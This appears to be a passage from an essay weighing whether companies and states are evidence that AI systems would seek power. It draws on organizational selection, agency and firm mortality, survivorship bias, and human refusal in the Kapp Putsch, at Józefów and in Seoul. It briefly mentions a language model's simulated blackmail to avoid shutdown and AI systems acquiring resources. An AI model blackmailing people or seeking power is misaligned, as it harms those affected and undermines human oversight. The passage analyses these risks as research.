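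Another defence is that people run both hair salons and oil companies, yet only some of these organizations expand. Jensen argued that enough debt could make managers shrink a company they had been enlarging. Growth therefore seems to depend heavily on what an organization rewards. People also design the rewards that shape AI systems, and they could accidentally reward a system for acquiring resources. The variation among organizations is good evidence that ambition alone isn't enough to make one grow. It doesn't show that an organization can grow without ambition, because the organizations being compared all have ambitious people in them.

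The sceptic also assumes that AI systems lack human motives, which may be wrong. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, including tycoons' memoirs and novels about scheming courtiers. They might pick up ambition from it, or at least the habit of acting as ambitious characters do. Boudry's explanation of the simulated blackmail, that the model was playing a role, partly supports this reply. A model that controlled a real e-mail account could do the same harm while playing a role as it could if it sincerely wanted to survive.

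How far this goes depends on what the models learn from the text and how developers train them afterwards. Human writing also describes modest shopkeepers and officials who obey the rules, and a model that faithfully imitated the founders in Hurst and Pugsley's survey would usually aim for a small firm. The reply doesn't cover systems that learn without human examples, such as a chess program that improves by playing against itself.

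If companies and states grow because their members gain from it, they are weaker evidence that power-seeking can arise without human-like motives, which was the reason for citing them. If AI systems seek power because they have absorbed human ambition, the best evidence for this is the behaviour of people and of the models themselves. Organizations add only the lesson that many ambitious parts can enlarge a whole that none of them controls. Someone can still argue that AI will either inherit human motives or find power useful without them, but the record of empire-building managers supports only the first possibility, and only if AI does inherit those motives.

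## Selection among organizations and how long they last

Organizations can come to gather resources even if nobody in them is ambitious. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only cars still moving are on that road. An onlooker might think the drivers had planned well, although none of them knew where the petrol was.

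Alchian thought business often worked this way. Firms face too much uncertainty to work out how to maximize profit, but the ones that happen to make a profit stay open and the others close. Firms also imitate rivals that seem successful, often without knowing which of the rival's habits matter. So if hoarding cash or buying up suppliers helps a firm survive, firms that do these things could become common, even if the first few did them by accident. This explanation would help anyone who cites organizations in the debate about AI, because it doesn't depend on managers wanting power.

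### What selection requires

Selection happens when organizations differ in some habit, the habit affects which of them survive, and new organizations copy the survivors' habits. Suppose a city has 100 bakeries. Ten keep a large cash reserve because their founders were nervous, and the other 90 pay out whatever they earn. Every decade a recession closes half of the bakeries without reserves but only a tenth of those with them. New owners then take over the empty shops. The table shows how many bakeries keep reserves if the new owners copy the survivors in proportion to their numbers, and how many do if only one new owner in ten keeps a reserve, as at the start.

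| Recessions so far | New owners copy survivors | New owners don't copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 26 | 17 |
| 4 | 54 | 22 |
| 6 | 79 | 25 |
| 10 | 98 | 30 |

With copying, nearly every bakery ends up hoarding cash, though nobody planned it and the newest owners may just think this is how people run bakeries. The number of bakeries that hoard cash never rises above 36 without copying, because each recession brings in new careless owners.

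The habit also has to last, because if every bakery could start saving as soon as a recession threatened, the nervous founders would have no advantage. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organizations mostly can't change that easily, and they founded the field of population ecology on this idea. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) sets out the reasoning. Reorganizing is expensive, and staff resist it. Leaders know too little about their own organization and its surroundings to design the right change, and the surroundings have usually changed again by the time they finish. Hannan and Freeman concluded that industries change mainly because new kinds of organization replace old ones.

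The population ecologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that customers and governments prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. An organization that keeps remaking itself loses these advantages, so the survivors tend to be rigid. But a rigid and reliable organization can be as small as a village notary's office, so population ecology is better at explaining why organizations persist than why some of them grow.

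### Growth by selection and growth for a purpose

A baker who saves to survive recessions has the same bank balance as one who saves out of habit. If the government began insuring bakeries against recessions, the first baker would find a better use for the money, while the second would go on saving until a competitor with lower prices drove her out of business. If a new danger arose, such as a flour shortage, the first would look for whatever resource could deal with it, but selection can only produce a useful habit after the danger has closed many bakeries.

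Only the first baker is an example of instrumental convergence, so selection supports the possibility claim but not the full tendency claim.

Selection also doesn't always lead to growth. A type of organization can become common because it is cheap to start, even if each one stays small and soon closes. Most of the founders in Hurst and Pugsley's survey wanted a small business, and new plumbers and hairdressers keep replacing the ones who retire. Evidence of selection also isn't evidence against purposeful growth, because planning could itself be a habit that helps firms survive, in which case selection would leave behind organizations that gather resources on purpose.

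### War and the territorial state

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He summed up his explanation by saying that war made the state and the state made war. A ruler who wants to defeat a neighbour needs money for an army, so the ruler hires officials to count the population and collect taxes. The officials stay on after the war, so the ruler can afford a bigger army next time. Rulers who raise less money lose their land to rulers who raise more. Tilly stressed that hardly any of these rulers intended to build the kind of state that resulted.

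In *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, Cederman, Girardin and colleagues read Tilly's slogan as a Darwinian argument that war leaves ever larger and more powerful states, but they think history has shown the argument's limits. It fits the twentieth century badly because empires broke up into smaller states, which is the main reason United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 now.

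Even earlier, war may not have had this effect outside Europe. Butcher (2025), summarizing a book written with Ryan Griffiths on non-Western states in the nineteenth century, reports that trade and war seem to have led these states to decentralize as often as to centralize. Butcher and Griffiths suggest that slow transport limited how much any ruler could control from a capital. If they are right, seeking more taxes and soldiers was an advantage only where roads, ships and messengers allowed rulers to govern the territory they conquered.

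In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), Hendrik Spruyt doubts that war alone decided which forms of government survived in Europe. The late Middle Ages had at least three successful ones: territorial kingdoms such as France, city-states such as Venice, and the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns around the Baltic and North Seas. The League was rich and won wars against kings. But it had no central authority that could bind its members, so a town could ignore a treaty the League had signed. Kings could make their subjects keep a bargain and could standardize coins, weights and laws within their borders. Kings preferred to deal with other rulers who could do the same. Princes and towns elsewhere copied the territorial state, and the League's assembly met for the last time in 1669.

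Spruyt's account includes all three ingredients of selection, since the forms differed, some lasted longer, and outsiders copied the winners. It also makes states a weaker example of disunited power, because the League was the least unified competitor and Spruyt thinks it lost partly for that reason. Three cases are too few to prove that unity wins in general, but they fit Pettit's view that groups have to become consistent to achieve much.

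### How long American agencies last

Selection can be strong only if many organizations disappear and those that disappear differ from those that remain. Researchers have measured this best for American government agencies, which have a reputation for lasting forever.

Herbert Kaufman encouraged that reputation with *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He identified 175 agencies that existed in 1923 and found that only 27 of them, about 15 per cent, had gone by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies that the American government created from 1946 onwards and reported that 62 per cent had ended by the close of 1997. (Lewis gives the number as 251, which is actually 59 per cent of 426, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.)

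Much of the difference comes from how Kaufman and Lewis chose their agencies. Suppose a government creates ten agencies every year, of which five last two years and five last 50. At any moment it has 5 × 2 = 10 short-lived agencies and 5 × 50 = 250 long-lived ones. A list made on any given day would therefore be 96 per cent long-lived agencies, although half of the agencies created close within two years. Kaufman started from a list of this kind for 1923, which left out agencies that had already closed. His study also missed any that began after 1923 and ended before 1973.

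Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to be abolished than independent ones. Lewis counts an agency as dead if it lost its name, location and function, even when its staff and some of its work moved elsewhere. For example, the Council on Economic Policy began in 1973 and was absorbed into the Economic Policy Board a year later. Many of the deaths Lewis counts are therefore reorganizations.

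The two results are easier to compare as annual hazard rates. An annual hazard rate is the chance that an organization that still exists will end within the next year. Losing 15 per cent of a group over 50 years is a hazard rate of about 0.3 per cent a year. Lewis's main analysis covers 251 deaths in 6,477 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency existing for one year), which is about 3.9 per cent a year, or roughly 12 times as high. Lewis's figure is the better guide to what usually happens to a new agency, because he starts counting when agencies are created.

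### Which agencies close

How long a government agency lasts depends a good deal on politics. Lewis found that an agency's hazard rate, meaning its risk of closing at a given time, was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. The rate was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by an act of Congress were about half as likely to close as those created by executive order or similar means.

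It is less clear whether resources protect an agency. Lewis found no significant difference in survival between agencies with and without their own line in the federal budget, and agencies that started with larger budgets were not significantly safer. Boin and colleagues studied 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011 and found that the quarter with the smallest budgets were about three times as likely to close as the rest. So a very small budget seems dangerous, at least for independent agencies, but there is little sign that an agency with an ordinary budget becomes safer as its budget grows.

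Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that a government agency's risk of being closed starts low, peaks about five years after its creation and then falls. Political scientists such as Anthony Downs had expected the risk to be highest when an agency is new and to fall every year as it gains allies. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians close an agency only after they have learned that it is failing or disobedient, and that this takes time because most of what an agency does never makes the news. They also found that agencies are safer when the government has a large deficit. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, for severance pay and for setting up whatever replaces it.

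Expansion can even endanger an organization. In 1995, Republicans in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators on science. Their official reason was to save money, but Carpenter and Lewis write that many Republicans resented its move into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. While the Democrats controlled Congress, nobody had punished the office for this.

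Boin and colleagues ran a similar test by recording every change in their agencies' stated missions. By the end of 2011, 74 of the 142 agencies, or 52 per cent, had closed. Overall, changing the mission made no difference to survival, which does not support Hannan and Freeman. But agencies that changed their mission in the year before Congress passed a law affecting them were about seven times as likely to close. Agencies that waited until two years after such a law were much less likely to close than others.

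These results give no support to the idea that agencies survive by seizing new purposes on their own initiative. They are weaker evidence than they seem that agencies do best by waiting for orders, because unprompted changes of this kind were rare, happening in only about one agency-year in 100. An agency may also rewrite its mission because it already knows that its enemies in Congress are preparing a law, in which case the change would be a result of the danger it faces.

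Organizations within the US federal government may be unusually likely to die. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations die and found the highest average rates in the US federal government, with private firms second. Glor had expected private firms to have the highest rates.

### What agencies do when someone threatens to close them

Some agencies fight when threatened, as many people expect. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in 1996, its head, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that doing so would save little in the long run and cost more in the short run. The department still exists, but it had powerful supporters, and a good argument from its head does not prove that the organization as a whole resisted.

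Askim, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, in *How Government Agencies React to Termination Threats*, found that Norwegian local governments facing a merger under a national programme went on a last-minute spending spree. Askim, Houlberg and Klausen (2022), in *Fiscal easing in local governments facing potential merger*, add that local governments start to spend more freely before they know whether they will merge, even if they want to merge.

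An organization can react strongly to the prospect of closure without trying to prevent it. Suppose a town of 2,000 people is about to join a city of 18,000. If the town borrows 10 million kroner for a swimming pool just before the merger, its residents will repay only about a tenth of the loan. A local government that does this is acting in its residents' interests, but it isn't trying to survive, and it has less money afterwards.

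The closing of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2025 is a recent case. President Kennedy had set the agency up in 1961, and it ran most of America's foreign aid. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered a freeze and review of foreign aid. By early February, the State Department was complaining that the agency had "long strayed from its original mission", according to Michigan Public's *Farewell to USAID* (2025). Some employees objected to actions they considered unlawful or dangerous. The Elcano Royal Institute's *America adrift* reports that the administration treated this as insubordination and put staff on leave.

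The review ended about 5,200 of USAID's 6,200 programmes, according to ABC News' *Secretary of State Rubio says purge of USAID programs complete*. The Congressional Research Service notes that staff reportedly received notice on 28 March that most of them would lose their jobs by July. FedManager's *USAID Cut to Almost Nothing as State Department Takes Over Aid Distribution* reports that the State Department took over the remaining programmes on 1 July, though courts were still reviewing some of the administration's actions. By 29 August, the Secretary of State was describing the agency as officially in "close out mode", according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Hands Over USAID Wind-Down to Trump Budget Director Vought* (2025).

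USAID was large and more than 60 years old, so Carpenter and Lewis's curve would have suggested that it was fairly safe. But it faced a hostile president whose party also controlled Congress, the combination that Lewis found most dangerous. Downs argued that a bureau survives only if it can show its worth to some group with influence over its resources, and most of the people who relied on USAID lived abroad and couldn't vote in American elections. *USAID programs now being run by State Department as agency ends operations* (Kekatos and Boccia, 2025) reported a study which found that the cuts could contribute to millions of deaths by 2030, but this did not save the agency. The case shows that size, age and a multi-billion-dollar budget are not always enough to protect an agency, though one case can't show how often large agencies fail to defend themselves.

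### Listed companies

Companies disappear faster than agencies. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. The yearly risk of disappearing was roughly the same at any age, so a company listed for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the following year as one listed for five. About half of the companies of any given age disappeared within ten years.

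With a constant hazard rate and a half-life of ten years, the share of companies left after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/10). After 50 years that is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, and after 100 years it is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. Daepp and colleagues got half-lives between 7 and 12 years from different statistical methods, and the long-run figures are very sensitive to this choice:

| Half-life | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years |
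|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 10 years | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 12 years | 5.6% | 0.3% |

Daepp and colleagues themselves put the chance of a company lasting 100 years at 0.0045 per cent, because they use a hazard rate of 0.1 a year for that estimate, which implies a half-life of about seven years. All of these figures extrapolate well beyond the 60 years of data. They are probably too low, since the same researchers found signs that more companies last a very long time than a constant hazard rate would predict.

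This study counts mergers and acquisitions as deaths, and they account for 45 per cent of the total. Bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8 per cent. If only bankruptcy and liquidation counted as deaths, the half-life of a company would be about 125 years instead of ten. Mergers are mixed evidence on the question of power, because the company that disappears has failed to preserve itself, but its factories and staff become part of a bigger one.

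The constant hazard rate is also some evidence about selection. Suppose half of a group of companies are fragile, with a 20 per cent chance of dying each year, and half are sturdy, with a 2 per cent chance. The average chance starts at 11 per cent and falls to about 2.3 per cent after 20 years, because nearly all the fragile companies have died. Real older companies aren't noticeably safer than younger ones, so either stock markets sort companies only weakly in this way, or companies become more vulnerable with age and the two effects cancel out. Companies also don't seem to become steadily safer by accumulating resources, though Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they entered the data tended to last longer.

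### The death of states

Fazal notes in *State Death* that half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival, although survival ought to depend on power more for states than for other organizations, since other states can conquer them. Location mattered more. States caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. Poland, which its neighbours divided up in the late eighteenth century, is the classic example.

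Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, reached a similar conclusion with a much longer list, which includes groups that controlled territory without other countries' recognition, such as Somaliland, as Gleditsch explains in a review. Lemke found that stronger states were no less likely to die and that states that won wars did not last longer. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of the book, confirms that states located between rivals are in particular danger.

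These results count against a simple version of selection in which weak states die and strong ones survive, at least over the last two centuries. They fit better with the idea that states seek power as a means to something else. In Fazal's account, the rivals take the territory between them out of fear, and two governments with quite different aims could share that fear. States in such cases do want power, even if having power does not reliably keep a state alive.

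Fazal found that conquest and occupation eliminated almost no states after 1945. States still take land from each other, usually in small pieces, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which describes Altman's book. A government that would once have had to arm itself or disappear can now survive with hardly any army, as Costa Rica has since 1948.

The evidence for earlier periods is thinner. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk of a premodern state ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. Their data covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a simulation of the Old World in which growing neighbours annex about 70 per cent of states and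 the rest collapse from within. The largest empires all collapse from within, and they don't outlast smaller states in proportion to their size. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they illustrate how states could benefit from expanding by conquest without becoming permanent.

### Totals that grow while their parts disappear

Governments have grown greatly even though their agencies come and go. In *Public Spending in the 20th Century* (2000), Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht estimated that government spending in a group of industrial countries averaged about 11 per cent of national income around 1870, 28 per cent in 1960 and 45 per cent in 1996. Most of the rise after 1960 had happened by 1980.

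These figures are some evidence that states accumulate power, but much of the money goes on pensions, health care and benefits, which voters asked for and which governments find very hard to redirect. A finance minister who must pay out most of the budget under existing laws has less freedom than the total suggests. Lewis's data show the same contrast on a smaller scale, since the number of federal agencies grew steadily after 1946 although more than half of the new ones closed. Whether American government resists closure therefore depends on whether one looks at the whole or at a typical agency.

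Business has become more concentrated too. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), by Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, found that the largest 1 per cent of American corporations held about 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 per cent in the 2010s. The companies at the top changed over that period.

Concentration can rise by chance alone, so a rise doesn't show that companies sought it, or even that selection favoured the ones that did. Imagine 1,024 companies of equal size that each toss a coin every decade, doubling in size on heads and halving on tails. After ten decades, on average, one company will have thrown ten heads and be 1,024 times its original size, and ten others will be 256 times theirs. These 11 companies, about 1 per cent of the total, will make up 38 per cent of the combined size of all the companies. They have no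 better strategy than the rest, even if their managers can offer plenty of explanations for their success.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose that of 1,000 new organizations, 100 expand aggressively and 900 stay modest. A century later, ten of the aggressive ones and nine of the modest ones remain. Someone who studied only these 19 would conclude that about half of all organizations seek to expand, when the true figure is a tenth. They would also overlook the 90 that expanded and failed, and might recommend expansion as a safe policy.

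Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, uses Scheffer and colleagues' data on premodern states to show how much survivorship bias can matter. A state that collapsed after a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, or historians may class it as an uprising, as they might class the 11-year Commonwealth of England. Wand assumes that states face a constant risk of ending and that a state's chance of appearing in the records rises with its age *t* as 1 − e^(−*pt*). If *p* were 0.01, a state that lasted ten years would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing, and one that lasted 300 years about 95 per cent. This model fits one of the two datasets almost exactly as well as the theory that young states are safer, and the other only slightly worse. Young states might therefore seem safer only because many that ended early are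 missing from the records.

Modern records have gaps of the same kind. Butcher and Griffiths began their list of forgotten nineteenth-century states with a book about the postage stamps of countries that no longer exist. *Before Colonization*, in the Asian Review of Books, mentions Dagestan (1834–1859) and Herat (1829–1863). Theories of international politics that ignore such places have mostly been about the states that survived.

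Survivorship bias considerably weakens the claim that organizations tend to seek power, because nearly all the famous examples are organizations that succeeded. Studies that follow organizations from the start show that most new agencies and listed companies disappear within a few decades, but none measured how many tried to gain power before they disappeared.

But the process that biases the sample also determines who ends up with the resources. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Africa as a Success Story* (2026), Africa had about 45,000 independent political communities in 1880, and at most 2 per cent of them resembled states. The researchers argue that the others had not failed to build states, but had rejected centralized rule in favour of local community. The vast majority of African political communities therefore did not concentrate power. Yet about 44 per cent of Africans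 lived in the few that resembled states, so these had on average at least 38 times as many people as the rest. By 1914 a handful of European governments controlled almost the whole continent, including the communities that had never sought to build an empire.

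## How dependence on human members restrains organizations

The governments that conquered Africa needed soldiers who would march, clerks who would keep accounts and taxpayers who would pay for both. Every powerful organization so far has needed people like these. Members bring ambition into an organization, but they also bring scruples and fears, and sometimes they refuse to cooperate.

Critics of the argument about AI could reply that companies and states have gathered a great deal of power and most people live with them well enough, so perhaps people could live with powerful AI systems too. Whether that follows depends on how much of the restraint on these organizations came from the people inside them.

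### What it takes to refuse

A government order does nothing until somebody carries it out. A minister who wants to shut down a newspaper needs an official to draft the order and police officers to lock the doors. They can refuse openly, or they can work slowly or lose the file, which is safer. They can also leak the plan, go on strike, resign, or defect to the minister's opponents with what they know.

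One person is enough to expose an illegal scheme. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If software does the work of 90 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, even though each of the remaining ten is as likely to expose it as before.

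A strike works only if so many people join that the employer can't manage without them. If a port needs 300 of its 500 dockers, 200 can walk out and the rest will still unload the ships.

People also respond to what others do, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled in 1978. For example, an officer might order ten guards to fire on a crowd. One guard will refuse whatever happens, another will refuse if one person already has, a third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, so all ten refuse. If a machine that always fires replaces the first guard, nobody refuses first, and the other nine fire too, though their attitudes haven't changed. Replacing a few people can therefore remove a disproportionate amount of restraint.

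Rulers depend on more people than most employers do. Soldiers and officials expect pay, which comes from taxpayers, and no government can imprison a whole population for refusing to pay taxes. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) used data on major resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to argue that peaceful campaigns are more likely than armed ones to make a regime's supporters change sides. An armed campaign gives the regime an excuse to hit back and its soldiers a reason to stay together. Campaigners may also choose peaceful methods where the soldiers are already wavering, which would explain part of the difference.

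### Four days in Berlin

On 13 March 1920 a brigade of right-wing troops marched into Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, who ran a group of agricultural banks, proclaimed himself chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. Kapp held the capital and had troops to defend it, but he gave up four days later.

In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966), a Chancellery official, says he collected the Chancellery's metal stamps before Kapp arrived and put them in his overcoat, because he remembered how unconvincing decrees looked without a stamp. When one of Kapp's men asked him to work for the new chancellor, he answered that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, and went home to pack. Meanwhile the trade unions had called a general strike. By 15 March Berlin had no transport, electricity, gas or running water, and the central bank was refusing to pay Kapp's side, according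 to German History in Documents and Images.

Brecht attributes the collapse equally to the workers and the senior officials, and also to the "shallowness of the whole venture". A better-prepared coup might have survived the same resistance. Refusal had also helped Kapp at the start, when the defence minister asked his generals to fight the brigade. All but one advised against it, on the principle that the German army does not shoot at the German army. Members who can refuse orders protect whatever they care about, which may not be the constitution.

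Brecht points out that officials faced a harder choice twelve years later, when the lawful president himself appointed Franz von Papen and then Adolf Hitler as chancellor. Most senior officials supported the president, as they had when their loyalty stopped a coup in 1920, and this time their support helped a dictator into office in 1933.

Members can also obstruct a ruler without openly refusing. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly with orders to break down the doors and drag out the lawmakers. Police blocked the entrances, but lawmakers got in, some by climbing over the walls, and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. In its judgment, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the court attributed the quick vote to public resistance and to soldiers and police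 who carried out their duties passively.

### The police battalion at Józefów

In July 1942 a German police unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101, received orders to round up the 1,800 Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the day from later interrogations of 210 battalion members.

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 were unlikely killers. Their average age was 39, most were working-class men from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany, and only about a quarter belonged to the Nazi party. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept as he gave the order, then offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to the task. When one man stepped forward, his captain began to berate him, but Trapp silenced the captain. Ten or twelve others in the battalion of about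 500 then stepped forward too.

More men dropped out during the day. Some asked a sergeant for other duties, some hung around the trucks looking busy, and some shot past their victims until an officer excused them. But most continued to the end, and by dusk they had killed about 1,500 people. The refusals saved nobody because the battalion had men to spare. When the shooting fell behind schedule, the officers moved another company in from the edge of the village to guard the prisoners, which freed more men to shoot.

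The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that by November 1943 the battalion had shot more than 38,000 people and deported another 45,000. Historians disagree about why the men did it. *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?* in The Wilson Quarterly presents Daniel Jonah Goldhagen's argument that they believed the killing was just. The angry captain and the comrades who swore at a man for shirking suggest that group pressure mattered too. If Goldhagen is right, the men had no objection that could have restrained the organization, but if group pressure explains more, many of them did object, though not strongly enough to break with the group.

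Kapp's 1920 putsch failed because he needed the cooperation of nearly everyone in Berlin and most of them refused. The commander at the 1942 Józefów massacre needed only some of his men to obey, and far more than enough did. Dependence on human members is therefore an unreliable restraint, and it has failed to prevent some of the worst things organizations have done.

### Who bears the penalties

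Self-interest can lead even members without a conscience to hold an organization back, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in his Arbital essay *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would risk prison, while much of the profit would go to others. So directors and employees will not go to "literally any lengths" to keep their company alive.

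Suppose a fraud would earn a company $500 million if undiscovered, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it will be discovered and the company fined $1 billion. The company can expect to gain 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 1,000 = $350 million. The executive who would have to arrange the fraud owns 0.2 per cent of the shares, so her part of the expected gain is $0.7 million. Discovery would also send her to prison, which she would pay $20 million to avoid, so that risk costs her the equivalent of 0.1 × 20 = $2 million. She turns down the fraud because this exceeds her share of the gain, even though the company could expect to profit.

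A founder with 10 per cent of the shares could expect a gain of $35 million against the same $2 million, and would go ahead. The argument therefore applies best to hired managers with small stakes. Executives can also pass the risk to junior employees by getting them to sign the papers.

The penalties also have to be likely. Just after the war, only four members of Battalion 101 faced legal consequences, according to the Holocaust Museum. Hamburg prosecutors put fourteen on trial in 1967, and five received prison terms. South Korea acted much faster. Its Constitutional Court ruled that the national police chief could not keep his post after carrying out orders he knew were unlawful, Newsday reports, and Yoon faced charges of rebellion, which can carry the death penalty. Such penalties may discourage the next president from trying the same thing, but they also give a ruler who has already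 broken the law a personal reason to hold on to power by almost any means.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that companies are a poor model for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He admits that tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically, but notes that the people in them might still balk at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. The example comes from a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI would have no private life to protect and no reason to balk at the plan.

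### If organizations stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base a much broader argument on the same dependence. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because these systems need human work and thought. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and their spending guides what companies produce. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would lose both that income and the influence it gives them.

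Kulveit and colleagues add to Tilly's account of war and taxes. They argue that rulers who wanted large armies and productive economies needed educated, reasonably willing citizens, so over time these rulers built schools and extended political rights. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce this dependence on citizens. AI companies could replace workers as the main source of tax revenue. Governments with automated police and weapons would not have to worry about officers and soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd, or about angering their families. Software that applied the law would leave officials less room for judgment.

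Workers would lose bargaining power if AI companies replaced them as a government's main source of tax revenue. Suppose workers provide 80% of the revenue. A general strike that halves their earnings, and so their taxes, cuts revenue by 40%. If AI companies provide 90% and workers only 10%, the same strike cuts it by 5%.

None of this requires a power-seeking AI system. Firms that keep people in charge lose customers to firms that don't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals, so each has a reason to automate even if its leaders would prefer that nobody did. The core of the argument, as Kulveit writes in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, is that civilization serves people mostly because they are extremely useful to it.

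Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little from their taxpayers, are the closest thing to a test of this restraint. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI and proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are fairly rich countries whose governments spend a lot on their citizens and give them little say. A state that doesn't need its people may still treat them generously, but they have few ways to make it do so. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and its citizens still pay high taxes.

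Automation might be less convenient for governments than the comparison with oil suggests. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI systems are not taxable persons under existing law, so a government would lose payroll taxes if AI replaced its country's workers. Until it found a way to tax the AI companies instead, it would have a strong reason to keep people employed.

Armed forces have fewer reasons to delay replacing people with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that AI systems should replace human operators because they are faster and may be cheaper. It also argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether automated weapons could allow the same kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in control of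 their weapons. A government would then be relying on the reluctance of enemy soldiers, much like the reluctance that saved the National Assembly in Seoul.

### Clerks and software

A milder version of this change has been going on in offices for decades. Hillis's clerk, for example, still has a job, but the clerk's software no longer allows exceptions to company policy, so the company no longer depends on the clerk's agreement. Whoever writes the software now has the power to make exceptions, and a policy that once needed the cooperation of a thousand clerks may need only that of a few programmers and their manager.

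Companies were reducing their dependence on particular people long before computers. In the discussion after Hillis's talk, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that the East India Company relied on clerks who had all learned the same handwriting and arithmetic, so that any clerk could take over from another. Such a company still needs clerks, but it can easily replace one who objects.

Reducing discretion can sometimes help, since a clerk who can bend the rules out of kindness can also bend them for a bribe. Nor does it take software to apply a rule senselessly, as officials did when they denied Bernt Balchen his citizenship. Even the clerk Hillis describes can still resign or call a journalist. When Gopnik doubted that corporate goals must conflict with human ones, Hillis replied that it was a matter of the balance of power. He said people can still influence large companies, but technology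 has done more to help the companies coordinate than to help individuals influence them.

Evidence about organizations that run with hardly any people is scarce, and much of the recent writing on them consists of proposals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), for instance, proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, in which AI agents would use the assets of a company with a human owner. It considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. An owner would not normally let the agents spend company assets on their own goals, but if the company was doing well, the owner might agree to pay them a kind of salary for that purpose. The owner's consent would still restrain the agents, but it would depend on one person who profits from giving it.

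A small staff can also have more leverage than a large one. If a port automates 990 of its 1,000 jobs, the ten engineers who maintain the cranes could shut it down by themselves. But the port's owners could guard against this by overpaying the engineers or choosing them for their loyalty, which is much easier to do with ten people than with a thousand.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He says a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet society rarely unites against anyone because people collude poorly. He expects AI systems to be just as bad at colluding, especially across borders, and therefore to restrain each other.

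In Kulveit and colleagues' account, though, companies and governments don't have to collude, because each stops relying on people for its own reasons. Cowen's lone individual is also protected by laws and customs that exist because people in general are useful and can make trouble together. It is unclear how well those protections would last if nobody were useful.

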